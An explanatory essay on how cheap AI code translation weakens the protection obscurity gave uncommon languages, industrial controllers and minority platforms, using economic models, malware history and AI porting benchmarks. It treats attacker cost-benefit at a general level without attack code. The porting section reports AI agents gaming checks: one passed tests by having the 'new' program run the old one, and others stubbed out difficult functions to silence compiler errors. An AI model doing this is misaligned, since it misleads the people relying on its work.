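# How cheap AI code translation weakens the protection obscurity gave to niche platforms

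## What protection by obscurity means and which systems have relied on it

Protection by obscurity is the safety a computer system has because attackers do not know it well or are not interested in it, regardless of how strong its defences are. Uncommon programming languages, old industrial equipment and operating systems with few users have all had some of this protection. Attacking such a system usually meant adapting tools built for a more common one, and few attackers had the skill. AI models that write and translate code can now do part of that work, so the protection may be weaker than it was.

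### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker could use, such as a programming mistake or a careless setting. It does no harm until somebody finds and uses it. An exploit is a program or technique that uses a vulnerability. Malware is the general word for harmful software. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as software or firmware (software built into a device) that is meant to do something unauthorised and damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. That is, it steals information, alters it or stops things working. Many attacks use an exploit to get into a system and then malware to carry out the rest of the attack.

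Porting means adapting a program to run in another language, on another operating system or on another device. It is needed because programs depend on the system they were written for. A Windows program opens files and sends messages through functions that Windows provides, and other operating systems provide different ones. Each type of processor also has its own set of instructions. Some ports take little more than running the same source code through a different compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into machine instructions. Others require large changes to the program. When Atari brought the arcade game Pac-Man to its 2600 home console in 1982, the console had so little memory that many of the visual features were dropped, and the ghosts flickered.

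Exploits tend to be hard to port because each usually depends on one flaw in certain versions of one product. If the new target does not have that flaw, the attacker has to find another. Ordinary malware is often easier to port because its tasks, such as copying files or recording keystrokes, are possible on almost any computer.

The porting cost is the money, time and skilled human help that one such adaptation takes. One of these can fall without the others. For example, an AI model might cut the time from a hundred hours to two but still produce a result that only an expert can check.

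### Three things that go by the name of obscurity

People call a system obscure when its design is secret, few people use it, or few people have the skill to attack it. These conditions often occur together, which is probably why one word covers all three, but a system can easily meet one without the others.

TETRA, a European radio standard, had a secret design, but millions of TETRA devices are in service, with users including police forces, emergency services, ports and power companies. FreeBSD, a free operating system descended from Unix, has public source code but few users compared with Windows. Industrial control networks are obscure because few attackers have the background to work with them. The equipment is widespread and some of the communication protocols are open standards, but NIST notes that control engineers usually run these networks and that the work takes different skills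 and experience from office computing.

Each kind of obscurity fails in its own way. A secret design stops being secret when someone takes the device apart or leaks the documents. A small user base stops protecting a platform when the users become valuable enough, or the attack easy enough, to make attacking worthwhile. A shortage of skilled attackers ends when people can learn the skills faster, hire someone who has them, or get a machine to do the work.

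### Kerckhoffs's principle, and why systems that break it can go unattacked

The best-known rule about secret designs dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs, a professor of German, published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Only the key, which is short and easy to change, has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the rule more bluntly as "the enemy knows the system."

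Security specialists have extended Kerckhoffs's principle well beyond ciphers, and now use "security by obscurity" as a term of disapproval. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, because the attacker first has to work out how it operates. They object to using obscurity as the main protection rather than as one measure among many. They argue that it gives a false sense of security and weakens the design over time, since outsiders cannot find the mistakes. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) disputes the principle itself, and remarks that practitioners had never stopped relying on obscurity, though without any recognisable method.

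Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule about what designers should assume, and a system that violates it may still go unattacked. TETRA radios, which date from the 1990s, violated it for decades. ETSI, the standards body responsible, refused throughout that time to let outsiders examine the encryption algorithms, according to *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* (2025), a post on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security. ETSI held that obscurity is also a form of security, as the website Crypto Museum reports.

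Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) gave the first public in-depth analysis in *All cops are broadcasting*. They recovered the secret algorithms from an ordinary radio and reported five serious vulnerabilities, two of them critical. One of the ciphers was deliberately weak, so anybody who knew the algorithm could listen in with few resources. Researchers could have found one of the worst problems without knowing the secret algorithms, but Meijer and colleagues suspect that the closed design discouraged people from looking.

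On the day of the disclosure, ETSI said that it knew of no exploitation of working networks. That is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because someone who only listens to radio traffic leaves little trace, and Meijer and colleagues think that hostile parties, including states, probably had the specification already. They also point out that non-disclosure agreements hinder law-abiding researchers far more than spies. The public record does not show whether few attackers tried to exploit the networks or some did and nobody noticed.

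A recent piece of game theory helps to explain how a badly protected system can stay out of trouble. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model a population of hackers who choose which system to search for flaws. "Good" hackers report what they find and "bad" ones exploit it. Whoever finds a flaw first wins that system, and a hacker's chance of winning rises with skill and falls with the number and skill of rivals. A hacker expects to gain

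z × V × P − k

from a system, where V is the system's value as a target, z is how strongly the hacker is motivated by a win, P is the chance of finding a flaw first, and k is the cost of examining the system. In the model k is zero for open systems and positive for closed ones.

Anyone can easily examine an open system, but only hackers who expect a large payoff find a closed one worth the effort. Bad hackers are more likely to expect one, because selling or using a flaw generally pays much better than reporting it. Park and Park prove that whoever finds a flaw in a closed system is more likely to be bad than a hacker picked at random from the population, while whoever finds one in an open system is less likely to be. With enough hackers in the game, a closed system is also more likely than an open one to suffer a successful attack overall.

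"Enough hackers" is the condition that matters for niche platforms. If n hackers on average examine a system, the chance that nobody does is roughly e to the power of minus n. For n = 5 that is under 1%, and Park and Park use this figure to argue that their result holds in realistic conditions. For a product that hardly anyone has heard of, a plausible value of n is 0.1, which makes the chance that nobody looks about 90%. Such a system can break Kerckhoffs's principle and still go untouched for years. If cheaper tools raised n to 1, the chance would drop to 37% even though the system hadn't changed. These figures come from a simplified model, not from measurements of real platforms. Park and Park know of no rigorous empirical study of the question, and suggest this is partly because nobody can observe how a closed system would have fared had it been open.

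The formula also separates the kinds of obscurity. A secret design raises k, the cost of looking. A small user base lowers V, what the system is worth to an attacker. A shortage of skilled people means fewer players, or players with a poor chance of success. Cheap AI help plausibly lowers k and brings in more players. It does not change V, but a small prize may now cover the cost of looking.

### The systems at issue

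**Long-tail languages** are programming languages with little public code for AI models to learn from. One example is COBOL, a business language from around 1960 that banks use for tasks such as posting payments to accounts. Banks and government offices still run a great deal of COBOL code but keep nearly all of it private, so the language is long-tail despite its wide use. The effect of AI is harder to predict for these languages than for others, because the scarcity of public code that kept human attackers ignorant of a language may also leave the models weak in it.

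**Legacy and industrial systems** are a larger and more worrying group. A legacy system is old hardware or software still in use, often without updates or people who know it well. Many are operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that run physical processes such as pumps, valves and power equipment. The typical device is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches machinery. In a waterworks, a PLC might spend years comparing the level in a tank with the level the operators have set, and starting or stopping a pump accordingly.

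NIST puts the usual lifetime of OT components at 10 to 15 years, against three to five for office computers, and some systems last more than 20. McNamara (2026), in *New Software. Old Hardware. Emerging Problems*, describes modern software running inside 30-year-old industrial systems. Old equipment may have no encryption, error logging or password protection, and too little memory to add them. Updates are slow even where the manufacturer still provides them, because the owner has to test each one and plan a shutdown days or weeks ahead. These weaknesses give attackers a reason to prefer such systems once they can reach them. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security, argues that attackers will concentrate on legacy software if defenders can find its flaws but cannot reliably fix them.

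Early operational technology (OT) had every kind of obscurity except a small user base. It ran proprietary protocols on specialised hardware. Owners also kept it isolated from other networks, which protected it in a way that didn't depend on obscurity. Both protections were weakening before AI models could write useful code. Standard network equipment has been replacing the proprietary kind, and companies have connected their plants to their offices and to remote maintenance staff. NIST warned owners in 2023 not to rely on "security by obscurity". The need for expertise lasted longer. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the effort and knowledge OT demanded often discouraged hackers, and that the security experts interviewed believe AI is dramatically lowering that barrier. These are practitioners' opinions rather than measurements.

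**Minority operating systems and products** have few users but are not necessarily old or secret. FreeBSD, for example, runs servers and network equipment, its developers actively maintain it, and its code is public. It is obscure mostly in the sense that attackers expect little gain from targeting it. A commercial accounting package used by a few hundred firms in one country has the same advantage, and its design is usually closed as well. Infosecurity Magazine has published the argument that closed, little-studied software has more undiscovered flaws because nobody has been looking for them.

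The groups overlap, and a single pump controller can belong to all of them. Engineers program many PLCs in specialised languages with little public code, and the controllers may also run an operating system that most programmers have never encountered.

### Obscure targets and obscure attack code

Easier porting can help an attacker in two ways, which discussions of AI and obscurity often confuse. The attacker can reach an obscure target, for instance by adapting a tool built for one make of industrial controller to another. Or the attacker can try to hide malware by writing it in an obscure language, even when the target is a common one, such as an office computer running Windows. Security products and human analysts are best at handling the usual languages, so a program in an unfamiliar one may get past them or take longer to understand. The hacking group APT36 has used uncommon languages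 in this way.

An attacker who uses a rare programming language only to hide has a much easier task than one who attacks an obscure system. The first attacker's target is familiar, the program can be tested on any cheap PC, and a compiler produces the machine instructions. The second attacker needs the obscure system, or a good copy of it, for testing. Damaging a plant may also require an engineer's knowledge of how that particular plant works and what would harm it. A language model that writes correct code in a rare language therefore supplies most of what the first attacker lacked, but perhaps only a small part of what the second needs.

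The evidence on obscure attack code comes from malware that defenders have caught and from tests of how well security products detect such code. The evidence on obscure targets comes from attacks on niche systems and from experiments in which researchers try to move an attack from one device to another and record how much effort it takes. A wave of malware in rare languages on Windows machines would not show whether waterworks are safe. Tests of how well AI models write code in rare languages are relevant to both uses of obscurity, but they are not conclusive for either.

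### The question in testable form

Obscurity protects systems through several barriers. Assessing AI's effect on a given system requires identifying which barriers protected it and finding separate evidence on whether AI lowers each one. Venture in Security, a newsletter about the security industry, claims that "AI spells the end of security by obscurity". That claim is untestable as stated because it treats these barriers as one.

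| Barrier | What would show that AI lowers it |
|---|---|
| Secret design | AI-assisted researchers work out how closed systems behave, or find flaws in them, faster or more cheaply than before |
| Few users | Attackers begin to go after small platforms that they used to pass over |
| Few skilled people | People without specialist training, or specialists in much less time, complete ports that used to need an expert |
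| Access to equipment, and process knowledge | Attacks succeed without a device to test on or an engineer to advise |

Each assessment has to compare what people can do with AI to what the same people could do without it, counting failed attempts and any expert help. The result can differ between systems. If AI lowers only the need for programming skill, a platform that nobody could program for loses most of its protection, while a plant whose controllers are on an isolated network loses little.

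## Why attackers have passed over small platforms

An attacker who wants money has to earn back the cost of learning a platform and adapting tools to it. Attacking a platform with few users may never earn that much, which is the usual explanation for why criminals have left small platforms alone. A break-even calculation helps to identify which small platforms this explanation fits well, and what AI would have to make cheaper before attackers took an interest.

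### The break-even calculation

Suppose an attacker can reach N potential victims on some platform. Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and a success brings in v. The attacker then expects to earn pv − c per attempt. Before the first attempt there is also a fixed cost, F, for learning the platform and adapting the tools. F is the porting cost expressed in money. The attack pays when

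N(pv − c) > F

so the smallest platform worth attacking has

N* = F / (pv − c)

reachable victims. If the attacker can reach only one user in ten, the platform needs ten times that many users.

As an invented example, suppose 5% of attempts succeed (p) and each success brings in $400 (v). An attempt then brings in $20 on average, or $10 after subtracting its $10 cost (c). If the fixed cost (F) is $50,000, the attacker needs 5,000 reachable victims to break even. If F drops to $500, 50 are enough. For a platform with 1,000 reachable users, that drop would turn the attacker's $40,000 loss into a $9,500 profit.

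If c rises to $25, attackers lose an average of $5 on every attempt. More victims only add to the loss, so attacks are unprofitable on a platform of any size, however cheap porting becomes. Porting cost protects a platform only if attacks would be profitable without it.

The $25 case is common if Florêncio and Herley are right. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), they tried to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year even though attackers could, in principle, pick the weakest point in each person's defences. They argued that someone who attacks people en masse needs a method that is profitable on average across all of them. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than those accounts are worth.

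An AI model that made such research almost free would lower c, not F. New attacks would then become profitable on platforms of every size, and users of common systems would be affected at least as much as anyone else. Cheap porting, by contrast, matters specifically to small platforms.

### O'Donnell's forecast for the Mac

For years, Apple's computers had far less malware than Windows. In the best-known attempt to quantify when that would change, *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, O'Donnell (2008) asked how large a market share the Mac would need before malware writers targeted it. He compared what an attacker would earn on each platform and left out costs.

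Let f be the share of computers that are not Macs, and v the value of infecting one machine of either kind. O'Donnell assumed that every non-Mac user ran antivirus software that caught 80% of new malware, and that no Mac user ran any. An attacker then does equally well on both when

(1 − 0.8) × f × v = (1 − f) × v

The v cancels and f is 5/6, so Macs become the better target once they make up more than a sixth of the market, about 16.7%.

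An attacker with limited time chooses the best target available, so a small platform can go untouched even when attacking it would more than break even, because attacking Windows pays more. AI could also ease this time constraint if it lets one person run several attacks at once.

For a while the forecast seemed accurate. In late 2010 the security company Sophos saw one or two attacks a week on Macs, compared with tens of thousands a day on Windows, according to Fortune's *Is Mac under a virus attack* (2011). Measured by web traffic, the Mac's share in February 2011 was 11.7 to 17.6% in the United States, Canada and several European countries, Engadget (2011) reported. Criminals then began selling a kit for building Mac malware. A researcher quoted in Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* called it the first of its kind.

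The big attack came earlier than O'Donnell had predicted, however. The Flashback malware infected around 700,000 Macs in April 2012, when the Mac's share was about 11%, as Rik Farrow noted in ;login:'s *Musings* (2012). O'Donnell explained that Windows antivirus software had become better than he had assumed, which made Windows less rewarding to attack. If d is the antivirus detection rate, the threshold share for Macs is (1 − d)/(2 − d). The Forbes journalist Andy Greenberg, in an article reposted on MacSurfer, used 93%, the score of the worst product in a recent test, and got a threshold of 6.5%. The best product in that test caught 99.7%, which would lower the threshold to 0.3%. The threshold would have matched the Mac's actual share of 11% if the detection rate had been 88%.

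One input could vary so much that the equation could have given almost any date, so the forecast is not much use for calculating when the attacks will start. It was right about the direction of change, and it identified a mechanism that matters for other small platforms: better defences on the common system make the uncommon ones more attractive to attackers.

O'Donnell also told Greenberg that he had left out the cost of switching targets, such as the time malware writers need to learn a new operating system. Including it should have made the predicted date later, but the attacks came earlier than he had predicted. This is not surprising for a platform as large as the Mac, because the invented F of $50,000 comes to about seven cents for each of Flashback's 700,000 victims.

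Observers of the malware trade at the time still thought the difficulty of switching platforms mattered. Windows criminals could buy malware for hundreds or thousands of dollars. There was no real market in Mac malware or in tools for writing it, so attackers had to build their own, and a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* believed this kept the scale of attacks low. The Windows trade, with its separate toolmakers, distributors and operators of infected machines, had taken twenty years to develop, according to SecurityWeek's *Dont panic over latest Mac malware story*. In the same article, the security researcher Charlie Miller called the Mac "safer, but less secure", like a farmhouse in the country with no locks.

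These accounts are consistent if attackers lacked skill rather than money. A criminal with $50,000 and no Mac programmer could not simply buy attack code for the Mac, whereas a few thousand dollars bought it ready-made for Windows. An AI model that ports code could supply attack code for small platforms without anyone first building a market for it.

The Mac never regained its old immunity. In 2021 Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said that Apple found the Mac's level of malware unacceptable and that individual infections could affect hundreds of thousands of people, according to Slashdot's *Craig Federighi Says the Mac Has An 'Unacceptable' Malware Problem*. Federighi was defending Apple's tighter control of the iPhone in court, so he had reason to stress the Mac's problems.

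Later theorists have dropped some of O'Donnell's simplifications but kept his main conclusion. *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* (Arce, 2026) models how users, attackers and platform companies respond to one another. Arce shows mathematically, rather than by measurement, that attackers still target a platform more as its market share grows, whatever its defences. In the model, stronger security also attracts users, who can in turn attract attackers.

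### Attackers who keep using what works

Much better data exist on the related question of when attackers build a new exploit for a platform they already attack. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, note that web attackers use only about 100 of the roughly 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases at scale. They argue that an exploit takes a lot of skilled work to build but very little effort to keep running. A "work-averse" attacker therefore stays with an old exploit until too many potential victims have patched their systems.

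They derive the best time to introduce the next one:

T* = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × Δθ × N]

C is the cost of building the new exploit, and r is the revenue from one infected machine. C/r is the number of infections needed to recover that cost, and it is closely related to N* above. N is the number of target machines, and Δθ is the additional share of them that the new exploit would open to attack. λ is the rate at which owners patch, and δ is the attacker's discount rate, which measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later.

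Attackers wait longer to add a new exploit if it is expensive to develop, and less time if it would reach many new machines. A second exploit for the same software version reaches hardly any new machines, so they have little reason to build one. If the development cost, C, falls to almost nothing, attackers no longer have a reason to wait, even when an exploit would reach few machines. Security standards have long assumed an attacker who eventually uses every flaw, which in the model is the special case where exploits cost nothing.

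Allodi and colleagues tested these ideas on records from the antivirus company Symantec, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. The records yielded about 2.3 million observations of one attack following another. In every category of software, the most common sequence was a repeat attack on the same vulnerability. Even among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the work, found that an exploit lasted about two years before another replaced it.

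In one exception, attackers used two different vulnerabilities in the same version of Internet Explorer, contrary to the model's prediction. The two flaws were so alike that the exploit for the second was essentially a rearranged copy of the first, so adapting it took almost no effort. This is a single pair within one product, but it is the closest case in the data to the conditions that cheap AI porting would create.

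The regressions explain only about 10% of the variation in how many machines were attacked, and the results for server software were mixed. The data set dates from 2013 and contains only attacks that Symantec's products detected. According to ;login:, the data comes from Windows computers, so applying the result to small platforms is an inference.

Allodi and colleagues concede that their pattern may instead arise because very few people can write working exploits and those few are busy. They doubt this because many sellers compete in the underground markets. Under either explanation, AI that made exploits easier to write would help attackers, both the many who avoid the work and the few who are too busy to do more of it.

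### Diversity as a defence

The economics also bear on an old argument that the world would be safer with more kinds of computer. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that Windows, which made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, had become a monoculture, like a region planted with a single crop. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda, programs that spread from machine to machine on their own, could quickly infect millions of computers because the next machine was likely to run the same software as the last. Adding more machines of the same kind gives no protection against this, so the paper recommended a mixture of systems.

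Geer lost his job over the report. In 2006 Microsoft announced that it would vary copies of Windows Vista to make it harder for viruses and worms to spread, and Geer spoke of "total vindication", according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). That was premature, since Farrow judged in 2012 that such protections had done little to reduce the large volume of Windows malware.

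A mixture of systems protects its users in two ways, and cheap porting affects them differently. The first is economic. Suppose 80,000 reachable people all use one platform and, as in the first set of invented numbers, each attempt earns $10. At an F of $50,000, attacking them all brings a profit of $750,000. If the same people are split evenly among twenty unrelated platforms, each platform brings in only $40,000, less than the $50,000 needed to attack it, so a profit-seeking attacker leaves all twenty alone. At an F of $500, attacking all twenty brings a profit of $790,000, and diversity gives almost no protection.

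The other protection is technical and should last longer. A worm still needs a different flaw for each system, and finding one is part of F. Geer and colleagues worried most about how fast a cascade would spread, and a mixture of systems still slows it down.

Bruce Schneier, one of the 2003 co-authors, returned to the subject on Schneier on Security in April 2026. He expected AI to produce large amounts of "instant software", written on demand for one person or organisation, and thought the resulting diversity would help defenders. He also noted that attackers can look for flaws across platforms and vendors and spread the cost over many targets. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how much each additional platform costs the attacker.

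### How quickly the fixed cost could fall

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. Their estimate comes from five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, which Roodman (2026) describes further in *The plunging price of thought*.

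*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of the annual fall in price, ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold depending on the test and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye found that the decline also slows with time, from a rate of 75-fold a year when a level of performance is first reached to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

The table applies the 13-fold figure to the invented example, again with $10 earned per attempt. In one version, the whole fixed cost is for AI use. In the other, $5,000 of it pays for test equipment and an expert to check the result, and that amount stays the same.

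| | Fixed cost, all AI | Victims needed | Fixed cost with $5,000 for equipment and expert | Victims needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $50,000 | 5,000 | $50,000 | 5,000 |
| After one year | $3,846 | 385 | $8,462 | 847 |
| After two years | $296 | 30 | $5,266 | 527 |

In the second version, an attacker needs at least 500 victims, however cheap AI gets. For a platform with 200 users, the price of AI soon stops mattering, and whether an attack is worthwhile depends on the price of the equipment and the expert.

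Even the first version is only a rough guide. Benchmarks consist of problems with known answers, while a port involves failed attempts and testing on a real system. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. The 13-fold figure also describes tasks that models can already do. Until a model can complete a given port, the fixed cost is mostly people's wages, which do not fall 13-fold a year. The cost may drop suddenly when a model first completes the port, and the steady decline begins only after that. Direct measurements of ports are therefore better evidence than general price trends. One measured port of an attack between industrial controllers cost $536, close to the lower figure in the example.

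### Where the profit calculation fails

O'Donnell treated every computer as equally valuable, and admitted that this was wrong for targeted attacks. He told Greenberg that a system controlling Iranian centrifuges was clearly worth more to an attacker than "Grandma's PC". For an attack on one particular victim, N is 1, and the attack pays if pv − c exceeds F. With p at 5% and c at $10, the victim must be worth about $1 million if the fixed cost is $50,000, but only $10,200 if it is $500. Cheap porting therefore makes targets of small businesses and local utilities with unusual systems, which a count of users would miss. Their owners might pay an extortionist tens of thousands of dollars to get those systems working again.

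States attack for intelligence or military advantage rather than profit, and $50,000 is a small sum for an intelligence agency. Allodi and colleagues exclude such groups from their model because these groups study a few valuable targets closely and tailor the attack to each. Obscurity probably never protected those targets much against a determined state, so they lose less when porting gets cheaper. Cheaper porting might still let a state prepare attacks on many more systems than its specialists could otherwise cover.

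Geer and colleagues were fairly relaxed about unique, valuable targets, because society can identify them and concentrate its defences on them. They thought advanced countries had largely done so by 2003. Schneier is now more worried, and lists the industrial software in power grids, refineries and chemical plants among the most vulnerable systems.

Some attackers want neither money nor strategic advantage. Allodi and colleagues note that the revenue in their model could be reputation on a hacker forum. The model could also cover political protest. People with such motives have small budgets and often little training, so a fall in F may change their behaviour more than anyone else's.

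Criminals may also find nothing to sell on an unusual system. They can use a hijacked Windows computer to commit advertising fraud, help flood a website with traffic or steal the owner's credit card number, and they already have customers for all of these. A pump controller holds no card numbers. If v is close to zero, pv stays below c even when porting is free. Extortion avoids this problem because the owner, who needs the system, pays the attacker directly. Carlini and others have argued that language models open up further ways of making money from exploits.

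## How well AI translates code in uncommon languages

Attackers rarely publish what a port cost them, but legitimate developers sometimes do. Researchers have also tested how well AI models write code in languages with little public code. By 2026, AI agents (models that can edit files and run commands by themselves) had ported a half-million-line program in 11 days and could write correct short programs in languages that almost nobody uses. The best results depended on a compiler and good tests, which niche platforms often lack.

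### How an AI agent ports a program

The agent reads the original source code and writes a new version, often one file at a time. It then runs the compiler, which reports where the code breaks the rules of the new language. The agent fixes these errors and recompiles until the program builds. It then runs tests, which check the program's output for given inputs, and fixes whatever fails. The port can therefore succeed even if the first draft is full of mistakes.

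*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an unusually large AI code translation. Bun is a popular tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from Zig, a fairly uncommon language, to Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors. Sumner works at Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

Sumner spent about three hours working out with the model how Zig patterns should map to Rust, then tried the resulting guide on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of the model translated the rest, and two copies reviewed each piece of work. None of the new code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. When the agents ran the full test suite on the project's servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, the number was down to 23.

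The loop works only if the agent has something to check its code against. Many rare languages have a free compiler, but makers of industrial equipment often supply theirs only with licensed engineering software. Documentation can fill in rules that the model did not learn in training. An emulator, a program that imitates another device, lets the agent run code without the device. However, someone must already have built the emulator, and it may not behave exactly like the device.

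Tests matter most at the end, when the code compiles but may still do the wrong thing. In its guide to large migrations, Anthropic treats good tests as a prerequisite and recommends running them on deliberately broken code to confirm they catch the faults. If there are no tests, the agent can run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs, provided the original still runs.

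### Languages with little public code

Early evidence suggests that a scarcity of public code in a language makes AI models weak in it. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports that MultiPL-E (2022), a benchmark that extended earlier Python tests to many languages, showed a strong correlation between models' performance in a language and how much of that language was in the training data.

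More recent multilingual benchmarks test models on repairing real faults in existing projects. *SWE-smith* (2025) introduced SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 repair tasks in nine languages, and reported that existing methods did markedly worse on it than on the original SWE-bench. But none of the nine languages is rare, and they include Java, C++, PHP and JavaScript. The other multilingual repair benchmarks that *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) surveys also concentrate on popular languages, so these benchmarks provide little evidence of how well models handle COBOL or industrial controller code.

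Li and Krishnamachari tested a much rarer language, Idris, whose compiler enforces unusually strict rules about the kinds of data a program handles. They counted 2,275 Idris projects on GitHub, compared with 33,058 for Erlang and about 24 million for Python. Without help, GPT-5 solved 45 of 50 programming exercises in Python, 35 of 47 in Erlang and 22 of 56 in Idris. Li and Krishnamachari then gave it several kinds of help with the Idris exercises it had failed.

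| Help given to GPT-5 | Idris exercises solved, out of 56 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Results of failed tests, up to five rounds | 27 |
| A guide to its own common mistakes | 30 |
| The Idris reference manual | 34 |
| Compiler errors and failed tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 |

The last method allowed more attempts than the others, but the extra attempts probably do not explain most of the gain, since five rounds of test results had helped no more than one round. On the hardest problems, GPT-5 spent most of its attempts fixing compiler errors and needed few changes once the code compiled. It apparently could work out how to solve many of these exercises and lacked only the rules of Idris, which the compiler supplied one error at a time.

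*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) has 80 problems in each of five deliberately strange programming languages. GitHub has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many projects in Python as in each of these languages. The problems are easy, such as sorting a list of numbers, and models solve nearly all of them in Python.

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six AI agents on four of the languages. The agents could run their programs and see what went wrong. On average, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. All six had scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test in Python, so their Python scores were a poor guide to how well they would do in the rare languages.

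The strongest agents often avoided writing the strange language directly. Brainfuck has only eight commands, so even simple tasks take hundreds or thousands of symbols, and one misplaced symbol can ruin the program. The agents wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a generator that produced 24,500 characters, and these passed every test. When the researchers banned generators, Opus solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79.

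Sharma and colleagues also tried to pass the technique on to weaker models. A written description of it hardly helped. A small library of ready-made generator code raised the number of Brainfuck problems solved from 12 to 64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 5 to 53 for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 4 to 7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. So one capable model or programmer can do the difficult part once and share it as working tools with others capable enough to use them.

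These experiments tested unfamiliar languages under otherwise convenient conditions. The languages are public and fully specified, the tools to run them are free, and the agents got error messages within moments. Developers of closed models also do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot rule out that the models had seen a fair amount of Brainfuck code.

### Whole programs

A useful program can have thousands of times more code than a coding exercise, and its parts depend on one another. AI still could not translate such programs in mid-2025. *ParEval-Repo* (2025) tested translation of scientific computing programs and found that models produced working versions of only the smallest ones, whatever method they used.

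*RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 21 real programs, using 11,616 tests hidden from the agents. The agents used either Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 and had up to four hours for each program. They passed an average of 91.3% of the tests for programs under 10,000 lines, 66.9% for those between 10,000 and 50,000, and 15.3% for larger ones. At least 95% of the translations compiled, so a successful build was very weak evidence that a program worked.

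Agents often stopped long before finishing. One produced only 1,059 lines when translating a 122,000-line program, and agents translating the task manager Taskwarrior typically implemented 10 to 12 of at least 52 commands. However, a low test score did not always mean that a lot of work remained. In one otherwise good translation, an off-by-one error caused 96% of the tests to fail.

Test scores can also be misleadingly high. In a trial with ten programs and no rule against shortcuts, OpenAI's Codex agent passed 99.5% of the tests, but only three of its results were real translations. In five cases the new program just ran the old one, which would be useless on a platform where the old program cannot run. Li and colleagues banned such shortcuts before the main experiment.

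Within months of these models' release, developers reported successful ports of programs in the size range where the benchmark scores had collapsed. The Rust port of Bun, which had 535,496 lines of Zig, passed its entire test suite after 11 days. Mike Krieger of Anthropic ported a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend, according to the company. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes a smaller port, in which Andreas Kling, who leads the Ladybird web browser project, moved the core of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The new version's output was identical to the old one's, and there were no regressions in more than 65,000 tests.

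| Port | Size | Time | AI use | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, Zig to Rust | 535,496 lines of Zig | 11 days | About $165,000 | One engineer planned the work and supervised the agents |
| Krieger's program, Python to TypeScript | 165,000 lines of TypeScript | A weekend | 27 million tokens (units of text) for the main part | One developer directed hundreds of agents |
| Ladybird's JavaScript engine, C++ to Rust | About 25,000 lines of Rust | About two weeks | Cost not given | One developer wrote hundreds of short instructions |

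Sumner thinks porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the program well about a year. Kling estimates several months for the Ladybird work. These are guesses by people pleased with the outcome, and all three ports used models that Anthropic sells. But Bun's code is public, and by June 2026 Anthropic was shipping the Rust version in Claude Code, so the port almost certainly works.

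The gap between the benchmark and the ports has several possible causes. Sumner used a newer model, kept it working for 11 days and corrected its instructions when it went wrong. When the agents began replacing difficult functions with empty ones to get rid of compiler errors, for example, he told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. The benchmark agents had no supervisor and ran for between 16 and 39 minutes on average. They also could not see the tests, whereas Bun's agents could work through more than a million checks one failure at a time. Gergely concludes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a port like this takes a motivated engineer who knows the program very well, an extremely thorough test suite and a willingness to spend heavily on AI.

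### COBOL and other legacy code

COBOL has the most money behind it of any uncommon language, because banks and governments want to move old programs to languages they can still hire people for. The public tests of COBOL translation are small. *COBOL-Coder* (2026), which trains models specifically for COBOL, introduces a benchmark of 143 matching pairs of COBOL and Java programs. Researchers can use it to test translation in either direction, and Java to COBOL is closer to what a newcomer to a COBOL system would need.

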